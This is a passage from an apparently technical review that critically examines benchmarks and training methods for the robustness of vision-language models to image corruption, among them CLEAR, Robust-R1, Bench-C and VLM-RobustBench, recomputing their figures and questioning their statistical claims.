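The trained model repaired 5% of images at low severity, 12% at mid and 36% at hard. To test whether the repairs mattered, Hao and colleagues kept the procedure the same but replaced the restored vectors with vectors from the damaged image. The hard score fell from 65.0 to 62.1. Since the model repairs only about a third of hard images, it lost roughly 8 points on those images. This is good evidence that the model uses the restored content, although some of the loss may come from giving it vectors unlike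 those it was trained on.

However, most of CLEAR's improvement comes from answering questions better in general, not from greater robustness. It gained 5.4 points over Bagel on hard images but also 3.4 on clean ones, so the drop from clean to hard images shrank by only 2 points. (The paper's text gives the clean gain as 4.11, which doesn't match its table.) The gain was 7.2 points for motion blur, about twice the clean gain, but only 3.6 for graffiti, so the model became hardly any more robust to graffiti.

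### Training on the corruptions in the test

CLEAR's training images had the same 16 corruption types as MMD-Bench, and both used three levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule for ImageNet-C forbids this overlap between training and test corruptions. The results on MMD-Bench therefore show that CLEAR can learn to handle these 16 types, but not whether it could handle types it wasn't trained on.

R-Bench comes closer to an independent test because another team made its images. CLEAR raised Bagel's score on it from 61.6 to 67.1. But R-Bench includes lens blur, motion blur, darkness, JPEG compression, swapped blocks and colour diffusion, which were all in CLEAR's training data. Hao and colleagues don't separate the results for these from the results for corruptions that were new to the model, such as JPEG2000 compression and clock jitter.

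The scores are consistent with R-Bench's 495 multiple-choice questions, so CLEAR's gain is about 27 questions. If its accuracy on the clean versions rose by 3.4 points, as on the six benchmarks, that would account for about 17 of them and leave about ten as a possible gain in robustness. The untrained Bagel scored 65.1 when a separate program restored the pictures first, which is also about ten questions below CLEAR. A difference of ten questions could easily be due to chance.

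*Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B to reason in words about the damage in a picture before answering. The model names the types of damage and their strength, describes their effect, and then reasons as if the picture were clean. The training set has 10,000 questions with corrupted images, each of which can have several types of corruption. The 16 types have nearly the same names as those in MMD-Bench.

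During reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for identifying the damage. With $s_i$ for the strength it states and $s^*_j$ for the true strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, the published formula is

$$r = \sum_{i}\sum_{j}\begin{cases}1-|s_i-s^*_j| & \text{if type } i \text{ is type } j\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the picture has motion blur of strength 0.5 and the model answers "motion blur, 0.7", the reward is 0.8. The formula fails when there are several types of corruption, because it compares every answer with every true type. A model that identifies three types perfectly gets 3 points for the matches and loses 6 for the other pairs, a total of −3, while a model that names nothing gets 0. As printed, the formula would discourage complete answers, though the code may differ from it.

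On R-Bench, *Robust-R1* raised the overall score from 48.5 to 50.2. In multiple choice, the gain was 14 questions out of 495. That is a small effect, much like the 1.2 points that text-only reasoning added to Bagel's R-Bench score. Tang and colleagues also corrupted the images of three other benchmarks, and they report a markedly smaller loss than for all the models they compared. Their own results contradict this:

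| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, clean | At full intensity | Drop | *Robust-R1*, clean | At full intensity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.6 | 74.5 | 6.1 | 81.4 | 75.4 | 6.1 |
| MMStar | 54.7 | 48.7 | 6.1 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 7.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.2 | 60.7 | 4.6 | 67.7 | 63.3 | 4.5 |

*Robust-R1* is more accurate at full intensity because it was already more accurate on clean images. Its accuracy drops as much as the original model's on two benchmarks and more on MMStar. Gemma 3 4B, another model in the comparison, lost only 1.9 to 2.6 points. So training on corrupted images didn't reduce the drop, even though the test apparently used types of corruption seen in training, and there was no gain in robustness to carry over to new types.

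Tang and colleagues also trained a version without the reasoning, which scored 44.7 on R-Bench, lower than the untrained model. They take this as proof that reasoning is essential. But much of the drop came from captioning, where this version may simply have learned to write short answers.

### Noise inside the model

Only the latent denoising method of Parikh and colleagues was tested entirely on corruptions that its own training step did not include. During training they left the pictures alone and damaged some of the vectors that the connector passes to the language model. If $z_i$ is the vector for one patch of the image and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, the damaged vector is

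$$\tilde{z}_i = (1-\tau_i)\,z_i + \tau_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

with $\tau_i$ chosen at random between 0 and 0.15. A tenth of the vectors got this noise, mostly those for the visually important patches, and another 2% were blanked out completely. For LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576 vectors per image, that is 57 noisy vectors and 11 blank ones. Besides learning to answer questions, the model had to reconstruct the clean features of the damaged patches from a layer halfway through the language model. Parikh and colleagues removed the extra parts after training, so the finished model is no slower.

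They then tested it on images with noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions at ImageNet-C severities 3 and 5. As a control, they trained a second copy of each model on the same data without the damaged vectors. The main comparison in *CLEAR* lacked this control and used the untrained Bagel as its baseline.

The table shows averages over ten of their benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. The severity-5 figures average all four kinds of corruption, and the drops come from unrounded values. (An eleventh benchmark, MME, uses a different scale.)

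| Model | Version | Clean | Severity 5 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | control | 52.5 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| | latent denoising | 53.4 | 48.6 | 4.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with SigLIP | control | 52.8 | 45.7 | 7.2 |
| | latent denoising | 55.2 | 48.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | control | 75.9 | 56.0 | 19.9 |
| | latent denoising | 77.7 | 59.0 | 18.8 |

Latent denoising raised the severity-5 score for every model, benchmark and kind of corruption. The drop from the clean score shrank much less, by 1.4 points for LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.2 for LLaVA-1.5 with SigLIP. The method evidently makes the models more accurate in general and perhaps slightly more robust. Its effect was no greater on image noise than on weather, so the benefit doesn't seem specific to noise.

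The results seem to come from a single training run per version, so another run might shift the averages by a few tenths. Individual scores vary too. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP and latent denoising scored higher under severe noise (37.3) than on clean images (36.2).

Most of Qwen2.5-VL's large drop comes from tasks that require reading text. Severe blur cut its OCRBench score by 62 points, from 82.3 to 19.9, while LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP lost only 19 points because it could read much less to begin with.

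Latent denoising didn't use corrupted images, so it doesn't answer the original question about training on them. *CLEAR* and *Robust-R1* trained on corrupted images but didn't hold out a corruption type for testing. MMD-Bench's four categories would make such a test easy to set up. A developer could train CLEAR on three categories, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each had been held out once. A control model trained the same way on clean images would show how much of any gain came from seeing corruption.

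## When accuracy holds but the answer has become less reliable (Bench-C)

A model may pick the right option on a blurred photograph and still be much less sure of it than on the sharp one. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference, so Bench-C also uses the probability that the model gives each option. The right option's probability can fall well before the answer changes. In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the 15 main ImageNet-C corruptions and the four extra ones, at all five severity levels, to the images for 849 multiple-choice questions. They tested 13 open models, with 6 to 16 billion parameters, on the resulting 80,655 images.

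### Selecting questions that react to corruption

The questions come from a pool of about 4,000, which Sui and colleagues drew from six existing datasets with about 200 for each type of task. Three small models (MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B) answered them on corrupted images. For each question, model and corruption type, this gave five answers, one per severity level. The Gini impurity measures how mixed the five are:

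$$G = \frac{1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2}{1-\frac{1}{K}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of the five answers that went to option $k$. Five identical answers give an impurity of 0. With four options and the answers A, A, A, B, B, the impurity is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16)/0.75 = 0.64. The average of $G$ over the three models and all corruption types is the question's discriminative power, $\kappa$.

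Sui and colleagues dropped every question with a $\kappa$ of 0. For each remaining question, they added $\kappa$ to a measure of how much its image and text differ from those already selected, and they kept the questions whose total was above average. Bench-C does not rank any of the three models used to select its questions, so it avoids the bias of MMCBench's hard set.

The formula compares the five corrupted versions with each other and leaves out the clean one. If a model answers A on the clean image and B at all five levels, $G$ is 0, although corruption changed the answer every time. $G$ is also 0 if one model always answers A and another always answers B. So $\kappa$ measures how much answers vary with severity, which isn't quite the same as how well a question separates models.

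Bench-C selects questions because the answers to many questions never change under corruption. A model may recognise a dog in every version of a picture, or answer from the question alone. Suppose 850 of 1,000 questions always get the same answer, and under corruption model A answers 30 fewer of the other 150 correctly and model B 60 fewer. Accuracy drops by 3 points for A and 6 for B on the full set, but by 20 and 40 points on the 150.

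Sui and colleagues argue that questions whose answers never change hide real gaps between models. Those questions do make the gaps look small, but they don't weaken the evidence. The comparison is 30 lost questions against 60 with or without them, because a question that never changes adds no noise. The benefit of leaving them out is a saving in computing time.

As with OCR-Robust's selected corruptions, selecting the questions inflates the average drop. Bench-C's largest accuracy drop is 11.5 points, for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. If corruption never changed an answer to the roughly 3,150 rejected questions, the drop over the whole pool would be about 2.4 points, and the true figure is probably in between. Sui and colleagues also weight the questions by $\kappa$ when they average, which probably raises the drop further. The selection also changed the mix of topics. About 30% of the questions come from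 a dataset of charts, documents and other text-heavy images, and web pages, maps and charts are among the largest categories.

### The Robustness Alignment Score

The Robustness Alignment Score (RAS) combines the change in a model's uncertainty with the change in its calibration error. Uncertainty is the entropy of the option probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$, scaled so that it is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely:

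$$S = \frac{-\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

Calibration error is the distance between the model's confidence in its answer and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$C = \left|\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \max_k p_k\,\right|$$

A right answer with a probability of 0.9 therefore has an error of 0.1, and a wrong answer with the same probability has an error of 0.9. Subtracting the clean values from the corrupted ones gives $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$, and the score is

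$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The product $[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+$ is a penalty for overconfidence, when a model becomes more certain but worse calibrated. The product $[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$ is a penalty for hesitation, when it becomes better calibrated but less certain. The score runs from −2 to 1, and higher is better.

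In an invented example, a question has four options and A is correct. On the clean image, the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the others. On the corrupted image, it gives A 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. The model still answers A, so accuracy doesn't change, but uncertainty rises from 0.31 to 0.96 and calibration error from 0.1 to 0.6. Neither penalty applies, and RAS is −0.5.

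Here is the same calculation for some other invented cases, always with the leftover probability split evenly:

| Clean answer | Corrupted answer | ΔS | ΔC | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, 0.9 | right, 0.4 | +0.65 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| right, 0.9 | wrong, 0.4 | +0.65 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| right, 0.9 | wrong, 0.9 | 0 | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| right, 0.4 | wrong, 0.9 | −0.65 | +0.30 | −0.49 |
| wrong, 0.9 | wrong, 0.4 | +0.65 | −0.50 | +0.18 |

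A model that keeps the right answer with a confidence of 0.4 scores worse than one that switches to a wrong answer with the same confidence. That makes sense for a measure of calibration, since low confidence fits a wrong answer better, but most users would prefer the right answer. The hesitation penalty is also odd, because in the last row it subtracts 0.32 when the model becomes less sure of a wrong answer, even though that is an improvement. RAS is a useful addition to accuracy but can't replace it.

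### Nearly the same ranking as the accuracy drop

These are seven of the 13 models, with RAS from the latest version of the paper:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under corruption | Drop (points) | Rank by drop | RAS | Rank by RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5% | 41.6% | 4.9 | 3 | −0.049 | 1 |
| Emu3 | 35.2% | 31.1% | 4.1 | 2 | −0.057 | 2 |
| Falcon2 | 44.1% | 40.0% | 4.0 | 1 | −0.058 | 3 |
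| SAIL-VL | 58.0% | 51.7% | 6.3 | 6 | −0.073 | 6 |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0% | 53.4% | 9.6 | 11 | −0.098 | 10 |
| Idefics3 | 56.1% | 46.6% | 9.4 | 10 | −0.101 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 66.7% | 55.2% | 11.5 | 13 | −0.118 | 13 |

RAS and the accuracy drop rank the 13 models almost identically, although Sui and colleagues stress the disagreements. Eight models have the same rank on both, the other five differ by one or two places, and the rank correlation is 0.96. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest accuracy under corruption but the worst RAS, which Sui and colleagues call silent structural damage. It also has the largest accuracy drop, which already shows much of that damage.

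The more accurate models tend to lose more, as they did in MLLM-IC, partly because weak models start closer to guessing. If guessing scores about 25%, corruption removes 40% of Emu3's margin over guessing and 28% of Qwen2.5-VL's. A model that ignored the picture would give the same probabilities every time and get a RAS of 0, which would rank it ahead of all 13 models.

### Silent losses, overconfident errors and answers that come back

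The score is more informative about single questions than about whole models. The signs of $\Delta S$ and $\Delta C$ sort each corrupted question into one of four groups:

| | Calibration gets worse | Calibration gets better |
|---|---|---|
| Less certain | degraded | hesitant |
| More certain | overconfident | stable |

The invented answer that fell from 0.9 to 0.4 is a silent case of "degraded" because accuracy doesn't change. For mPLUG-Owl3 under the strongest snow, RAS ranged from −0.128 to +0.071 among answers whose correctness didn't change. Overconfident errors are more worrying in practice, because software that sends uncertain answers to a person for checking would let these errors through.

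Sui and colleagues also analyse questions that a model got right on the clean image separately from those it got wrong. On the originally correct ones, RAS is negative for most models and corruptions, and worst under blur. On the originally wrong ones, it is mostly near zero or below. Idefics3 is notably weak on the questions it had right, but its RAS on those it had wrong is positive under every corruption. Sui and colleagues attribute this to unstable internal representations.

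Some of this contrast comes from how RAS is calculated. A right answer with 0.95 confidence has a calibration error of only 0.05, so it can hardly improve, and a wrong answer with the same confidence can hardly get worse. Any disturbance will therefore tend to lower RAS on the originally correct questions and raise it on the others. This tendency is stronger for confident models such as Idefics3, which has the lowest uncertainty of the 13 models on clean images.

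Across the five severity levels, some right answers turn wrong and then become right again at a higher level (transient loss), while others stay wrong (persistent loss). Even transient losses came with higher uncertainty and worse calibration in all 13 models. In persistent losses, most models also became less certain, but Gemma 3 became more certain as it went wrong. Corrections can also be transient or persistent, and the persistent ones were better supported by the models' probabilities. Bench-C shows the share of each path only through marker sizes in a chart, so it's hard to say how common each one is.

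Counts of changed answers are available for some cases at severity 1, and they can be large. Elastic deformation at that severity turned 66 of Falcon2's right answers wrong and 69 of its wrong answers right. These 135 changes affected 16% of the set but raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Accuracy gains under mild corruption

An earlier version of the paper lists 28 combinations of model and corruption type, including Falcon2's, in which severity 1 raised accuracy. (Such a gain appears as a negative value in measures that subtract the clean error.) That is 11% of the 13 × 19 = 247 combinations, so even the mildest level usually does some harm. If mild corruption only shuffled a few answers, accuracy would rise in nearly half of the combinations.

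The largest gain was Falcon2's under brightness. It lost 29 right answers and gained 40, a net gain of 11 out of 849 questions. If each of the 69 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would occur nearly one time in four. None of the 28 gains is large enough to rule out chance by itself, and the largest is even weaker evidence because it was picked from 247 results.

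Sui and colleagues use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion. They call the gains illusory because RAS is negative in all 28 cases. This argument is weaker than it looks because the penalties in RAS can only lower the score. For example, if one question has $\Delta C = 0.2$ and $\Delta S = -0.2$ and another has the signs reversed, the average changes are zero, but the scores are −0.24 and +0.16, with a mean of −0.04. Random changes in the probabilities can therefore make RAS negative without any overall decline. In five of the 28 cases, RAS was negative even though the model was on average both more certain and better calibrated.

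Spatter accounts for five of the gains. Sui and colleagues suggest that spatter's random drops may cover misleading fine textures and leave the model with the larger shapes. This could be true, but each of the five gains amounts to only three to six questions.

### The visual quality paradox

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) report larger gains in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They use "paradox" for the finding that a model can do better on images that people consider worse. They applied Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog with the imagecorruptions library, and tested the models on MathVista (mathematics with figures), MMMU, ScienceQA, TextVQA and MME (perception and reasoning tasks). The table gives accuracy on clean images and, in brackets, the average change over the five degradations. It leaves out MME, which has a different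 scale.

| Dataset | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.6 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 23.3 (+1.1) | 26.5 (+1.5) | 61.6 (−4.6) |
| MMMU | 28.7 (+0.2) | 34.2 (−0.3) | 43.7 (−2.1) |
| ScienceQA, questions with images | 64.9 (−0.3) | 71.3 (+0.4) | 79.3 (−3.2) |
| TextVQA | 58.2 (−3.1) | 63.8 (−7.0) | 77.9 (−14.0) |

Only the two LLaVA models ever scored above their clean results, mostly on MathVista, where both get about three in four questions wrong. Qwen2.5-VL never did so on any dataset under any degradation. The paradox therefore appeared only in some weaker models on some hard tasks. All three models got worse at reading text under degradation.

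Xing and colleagues think that degradation may remove irrelevant detail and help a model to focus. To test this, they measured how strongly the model attends to each region of the image when answering a question, compared with when it is simply asked to describe the image. On ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5's attention was generally more concentrated on degraded images, especially at higher severity. But its average accuracy on those images fell by 0.3 points, and its accuracy under snow and fog fell by 1.3 to 1.4 points, so more concentrated attention doesn't guarantee a better answer. A stronger test would compare the questions whose answers changed from wrong to right with those that changed from right to wrong, and check whether attention had moved to the relevant region only in the first group.

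They also built a method that blurs or sharpens each image by an amount it learns during the test. This raised LLaVA-1.5's MathVista score by 1.1 points on the original images. The method also adjusts small parts of the image encoder, so the gain could come from that rather than the change in sharpness.

Chance explains why weak models gain more often. When an answer changes, a right one always becomes wrong, while a wrong one becomes right only sometimes. Suppose that corruption changes a tenth of the answers on 1,000 four-option questions, and that a changed wrong answer lands on the correct option one time in three:

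| | Weak model (300 right) | Strong model (700 right) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost | 30 | 70 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 23 | 10 |
| Expected change | −7 | −60 |
| Typical random variation | ±7 | ±9 |

The weak model would show a gain about one time in six, and the strong one almost never. The Bench-C results fit this pattern. Only four of its 13 models showed no gain at severity 1, including the three with the highest clean accuracy.

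On MathVista, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.8 to 1.5 points higher under all five degradations than on clean images. These gains could be due to chance, because all five are measured against the same clean score. If the test was the usual 1,000-question version, which the published percentages fit, that score has a sampling error of 1.3 points, so a clean score that was slightly low by chance would produce all five gains. The study also reports two different clean scores for LLaVA-1.5 on the reasoning part of MME, 357.85 in one table and 316.43 in another. They differ by 41 points, while no degradation changed the score by more than 32.

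LLaVA-1.6's gains of 4.2 points under fog and 3.3 under noise are harder to dismiss as chance. The fog results need checking, though, because Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision have exactly the same scores in the appendix under fog as on clean images, in every category of both MathVista and MMMU. Either the fog was never applied to those models' images or someone copied the clean rows. Qwen2.5-VL also scored 0.00 on ScienceQA's image questions in all ten cases where a restoration program had cleaned up the degraded images. That is far below guessing and suggests a failed run, so Xing and colleagues' conclusion that restoration often doesn't help should not rest on that model.

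Testing many settings and reporting the best ones also creates apparent gains. *VLM-RobustBench* tests 133 corrupted settings for each combination of model and dataset. If no setting had a real effect and each score had an independent random error of 1 point, the best of the 133 would appear to gain about 2.6 points.

So chance and selection can account for the gains in Bench-C and for most of those in the paradox study. LLaVA-1.6 may still really benefit from less detail on MathVista. One could test this by adding noise to the same images with several random seeds. On questions where less detail really helps, the model's wrong answer should become correct with nearly every seed, while answers corrected by chance would become wrong again with other seeds.

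### Losses that the text answers don't show

*Response Wide Shut?* trains probes, simple classifiers that try to name the main object in a picture from the vectors at one stage of the model. It places probes after the image encoder, after the connector and at the output of the language model, and compares their predictions with the model's written answers. The pictures come from Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, with noise, blur or snow added.

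| Model | Encoder probe, clean | Change | Connector probe, clean | Change | Text answers, clean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 | −2.8 | 99.0 | −3.6 | 38.0 | +0.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 | −2.7 | 98.6 | −2.7 | 70.0 | −0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 | −6.0 | 95.8 | −6.5 | 90.2 | −2.8 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3 | −7.6 | 96.6 | −8.4 | 94.1 | −6.8 |

BLIP-2 appears the most robust of the four models when judged by text answers alone, but it names the object correctly in only 38% of clean pictures, while a probe on its encoder's vectors gets 98%. According to *Response Wide Shut?*, the text answers only appear robust because so much visual information fails to reach them in the first place. This explanation fits the two BLIP models well. LLaVA-NEXT makes good use of its encoder, and its text answers show nearly all of the loss from corruption.

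In the single-corruption results, snow also raised LLaVA-1.5's text accuracy, from 90.2% to 91.6%, but the encoder probe's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 95.6%. The encoder's output was slightly harder to decode, so the higher text score doesn't mean that the snow made the object clearer.

Probes can learn a task themselves instead of revealing what the vectors contain. To check for this, the researchers trained probes on LLaVA-NEXT's vectors with randomly shuffled labels, and these reached only 10 to 16% on Pascal VOC, which supports the results on clean pictures. The losses under corruption are less certain. If the probes were trained only on clean pictures, corruption may have moved the vectors to where a simple classifier fails, even though the information is still there and the language model can use it. Training a second set of probes on corrupted pictures would distinguish this from a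 real loss of information.

### Models that give only text

Probes and exact option probabilities are unavailable for a model that returns only text. A single answer of "B" looks the same whether B had a probability of 0.9 or 0.4. Sui and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, with random sampling turned on, and counting how often each option comes up. They checked the method on Qwen3-VL-Plus, for which they also had the real probabilities. RAS was −0.036 from sampling and −0.037 from the real probabilities. The agreement is encouraging, but the check covered only 100 questions and one corruption type.

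Sampling 20 answers for each image in Bench-C would also take 1.6 million requests, and the probability estimates would still be coarse, because an option with a probability of 1% would usually not appear in 20 tries. Sui and colleagues tested GPT-4o on only 100 questions, where its accuracy fell 7.6 points from 68.0% and its RAS was −0.106.

Even exact probabilities cover only the listed options, so applying them to captions or free-text answers takes further work. They also don't show whether a model's confidence comes from the image or from the question alone. Testing that requires the no-image baseline, which can be run on every model, including those that return only text.

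## Mild distortions that do more harm than severe ones (VLM-RobustBench)

*VLM-RobustBench*, by Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, tests each model on clean pictures, on 133 altered versions of the pictures, and on the questions alone as a no-image baseline. Their main claim is that the visible severity of a distortion is a poor guide to the harm it does. On one dataset, a slight glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while darkening the pictures almost to black lowered it by only 1.6. They call current models "semantically strong but spatially fragile".

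### Models, questions and settings

Forty-two of the 49 types of change come at low, mid and high severity, and the other seven are either on or off, which makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. The graded types include most of the ImageNet-C corruptions, as well as rotation, shear, blocked-out areas, enlargement, shrinking and watermarks. The on/off types are two mirror flips, greyscale, colour inversion, swapped colour channels and two automatic contrast adjustments.

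The benchmark uses 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level problems with ten options each. Both are 20% samples that keep the original mix of topics. Testing each model still takes 135 runs per dataset, including the clean and no-image runs.

The March 2026 preprint of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 11 open models, including two "thinking" versions whose results are reported separately. The ICML 2026 version covers 15 models from five families, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same headline drops of about 8 points for slight glass blur and up to 34 for the worst setting. The detailed figures below come from the preprint and, except in the comparison of reasoning modes, cover the nine models that answer directly.

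The published scores don't quite fit the stated numbers of questions. Qwen3-VL 4B's clean score on MMMU-Pro is 31.5%, but with the stated 532 questions, 167 right answers would give 31.4% and 168 would give 31.6%. The nine clean MMMU-Pro scores and the drops listed for each model all fit 324 questions. On MMBench, the most precise figures fit 853 questions, too close to the stated 869 to matter. The paper doesn't mention leaving any questions out. If the MMMU-Pro results come from 324 questions, chance affects them more than it would with 532.

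### Visual gain and relative corruption error

The relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of the visual gain that a corruption removes. With $A_0$, $A_c$ and $A_\varnothing$ for accuracy on clean images, on corrupted images and without images,

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{A_0 - A_c}{A_0 - A_\varnothing}$$

At 100%, the model does as well with no picture as with the corrupted one, and above 100% it does better with no picture. Shi and colleagues used the same idea in ChEF, but with random guessing as the baseline.

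Qwen3-VL 30B shows why the baseline matters:

| | MMBench, strongest upsampling | MMMU-Pro, strongest elastic distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.7% | 40.7% |
| No-image baseline | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| Visual gain (points) | 47.7 | 17.0 |
| Accuracy drop (points) | 29.4 | 13.9 |
| Relative drop | 32% | 34% |
| RCE | 62% | 82% |

The relative drops are almost equal, but the elastic distortion removed far more of what the picture had contributed.

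RCE becomes unstable when the visual gain is small, as ChEF's measure does near chance. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL 4B gains 7.1 points from the images, or 23 questions out of 324. Two corruption settings each lower its score by 7.4 points, or 24 questions, so their RCE is 104%. Both leave the model just one question below its no-image baseline, though Saxena and colleagues call these corruptions "truly adversarial".

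The same model has a mean RCE of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, and Saxena and colleagues take this to mean that corruption improves its performance. In points, the improvement is 6.8% of 7.1, or about 0.5, which is one or two questions. All 133 comparisons use the same clean score, so if that score was two questions too low by chance, most settings would appear to help. (Chance could also explain most of the gains under mild corruption that Sui and colleagues reported.)

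### An average of 2.5 points and a maximum of 34

Multiplying the mean RCE by the visual gain turns it back into an average drop in percentage points:

| Model | MMBench: visual gain | Mean RCE | Mean drop | Largest drop | MMMU-Pro: visual gain | Mean RCE | Mean drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 48.2 | 3.9% | 1.9 | 26.3 | 7.1 | −6.8% | −0.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 48.2 | 5.2% | 2.5 | 30.2 | 11.4 | 4.7% | 0.5 | 9.0 |
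| Qwen3-VL 30B | 47.7 | 3.5% | 1.7 | 29.4 | 17.0 | 12.1% | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 44.9 | 7.7% | 3.5 | 30.5 | 12.3 | 11.6% | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 50.8 | 6.5% | 3.3 | 31.7 | 14.2 | 16.5% | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 44.5 | 6.0% | 2.7 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 5.2% | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Molmo2 4B | 43.6 | 5.5% | 2.4 | 33.1 | 12.0 | 4.9% | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 48.4 | 4.4% | 2.1 | 33.9 | 7.4 | 1.0% | 0.1 | 5.6 |
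| Gemma 3 12B | 44.1 | 6.4% | 2.8 | 32.1 | 10.8 | 24.2% | 2.6 | 9.9 |

The headline figure of "up to 34 points" is Molmo2 8B's drop on MMBench in its worst setting. Its average drop over all 133 settings is 2.1 points. The average for the nine models is about 2.5 points on MMBench and about 1.1 on MMMU-Pro. Gemma's mean RCE of 24.2% corresponds to a drop of only 2.6 points.

Both figures are correct. Saxena and colleagues are right to look at the worst cases too, because an average over 133 settings, many of them nearly harmless, would hide a serious weakness. But a user whose pictures never go through the worst setting will see a loss much smaller than 34 points.

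A few types of change do most of the damage. These are the MMBench drops, in points, for the two families with full results:

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | Mid | High | InternVL3.5: low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 | 13.1 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
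| Solarisation | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Zoom blur is near the top again, as it was in the tests by Chen, Qiu and Ishmam and their colleagues.

Upsampling is the most harmful change for all nine models on MMBench, with an average drop of about 31 points at the high level, but its effect on the picture is unclear. The list of settings gives only an enlargement factor (1.5, 3 or 6) and the note "interpolation". Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, whereas the strongest shrinking, to 15% of the width and height, discards about 98% of the pixels and yet lowers scores by only about 7 points. If the program crops the enlarged picture back to its original size, which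 could be checked in the code, a factor of 6 leaves 1/36 of the scene, and the models fail because the subject is no longer there. The drop would then reflect lost content rather than a weakness for resampling.

### Flipped and inverted pictures

The on/off changes also did a lot of harm. The percentages here are shares of the average visual gain, which is 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro:

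| Change | MMBench drop (points) | Share of visual gain | MMMU-Pro drop (points) | Share of visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 22% | 4.2 | 35% |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 22% | 1.4 | 12% |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 15% | 3.6 | 30% |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 7% | 0.4 | 3% |

Only three of the 42 graded corruptions did more harm on MMBench at high severity than the vertical flip. Saxena and colleagues infer that models have strong priors about image orientation. They also conclude from the larger drops on MMBench that flips harm perception far more than reasoning. But both flips remove a larger share of the visual gain on MMMU-Pro, so their own measure supports the opposite conclusion.

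Some of these errors may be correct answers to the altered picture. A horizontal flip swaps left and right and mirrors any writing, and colour inversion turns a red bus cyan, but the labels stay the same. Among MMBench's question categories, image style has the largest average drop, at 5.3 points, and a solarised or inverted photograph arguably has a different style from the original. Saxena and colleagues don't report how many labels each change makes wrong, so it's unclear how much of the 10-point drops comes from the models' mistakes.

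### What low and high mean

Comparing slight glass blur with extreme darkness assumes that "low" and "high" are comparable across types of corruption. Saxena and colleagues set the levels separately for each type, in an order that looks increasingly severe, and didn't ask people to rate the results. "High" therefore means only that a picture is worse than the mid version of the same corruption.

The settings confirm that the labels don't match across types:

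- **Brightness.** The high level multiplies every colour value by 0.1. The picture looks almost black on a screen, but it still has up to 26 of the original 256 brightness steps, and multiplying by ten would restore most outlines.
- **Noise.** High Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, between the two mildest levels of ImageNet-C. Low shot noise uses $c = 25$. If the formula is the one in ImageNet-C, its standard deviation at mid-grey is $\sqrt{0.5/25} \approx 0.14$. The "low" version of one noise is thus stronger than the "high" version of the other.
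- **JPEG compression.** The high level is quality 20, not far from the quality of 25 that ImageNet-C uses at severity 1.
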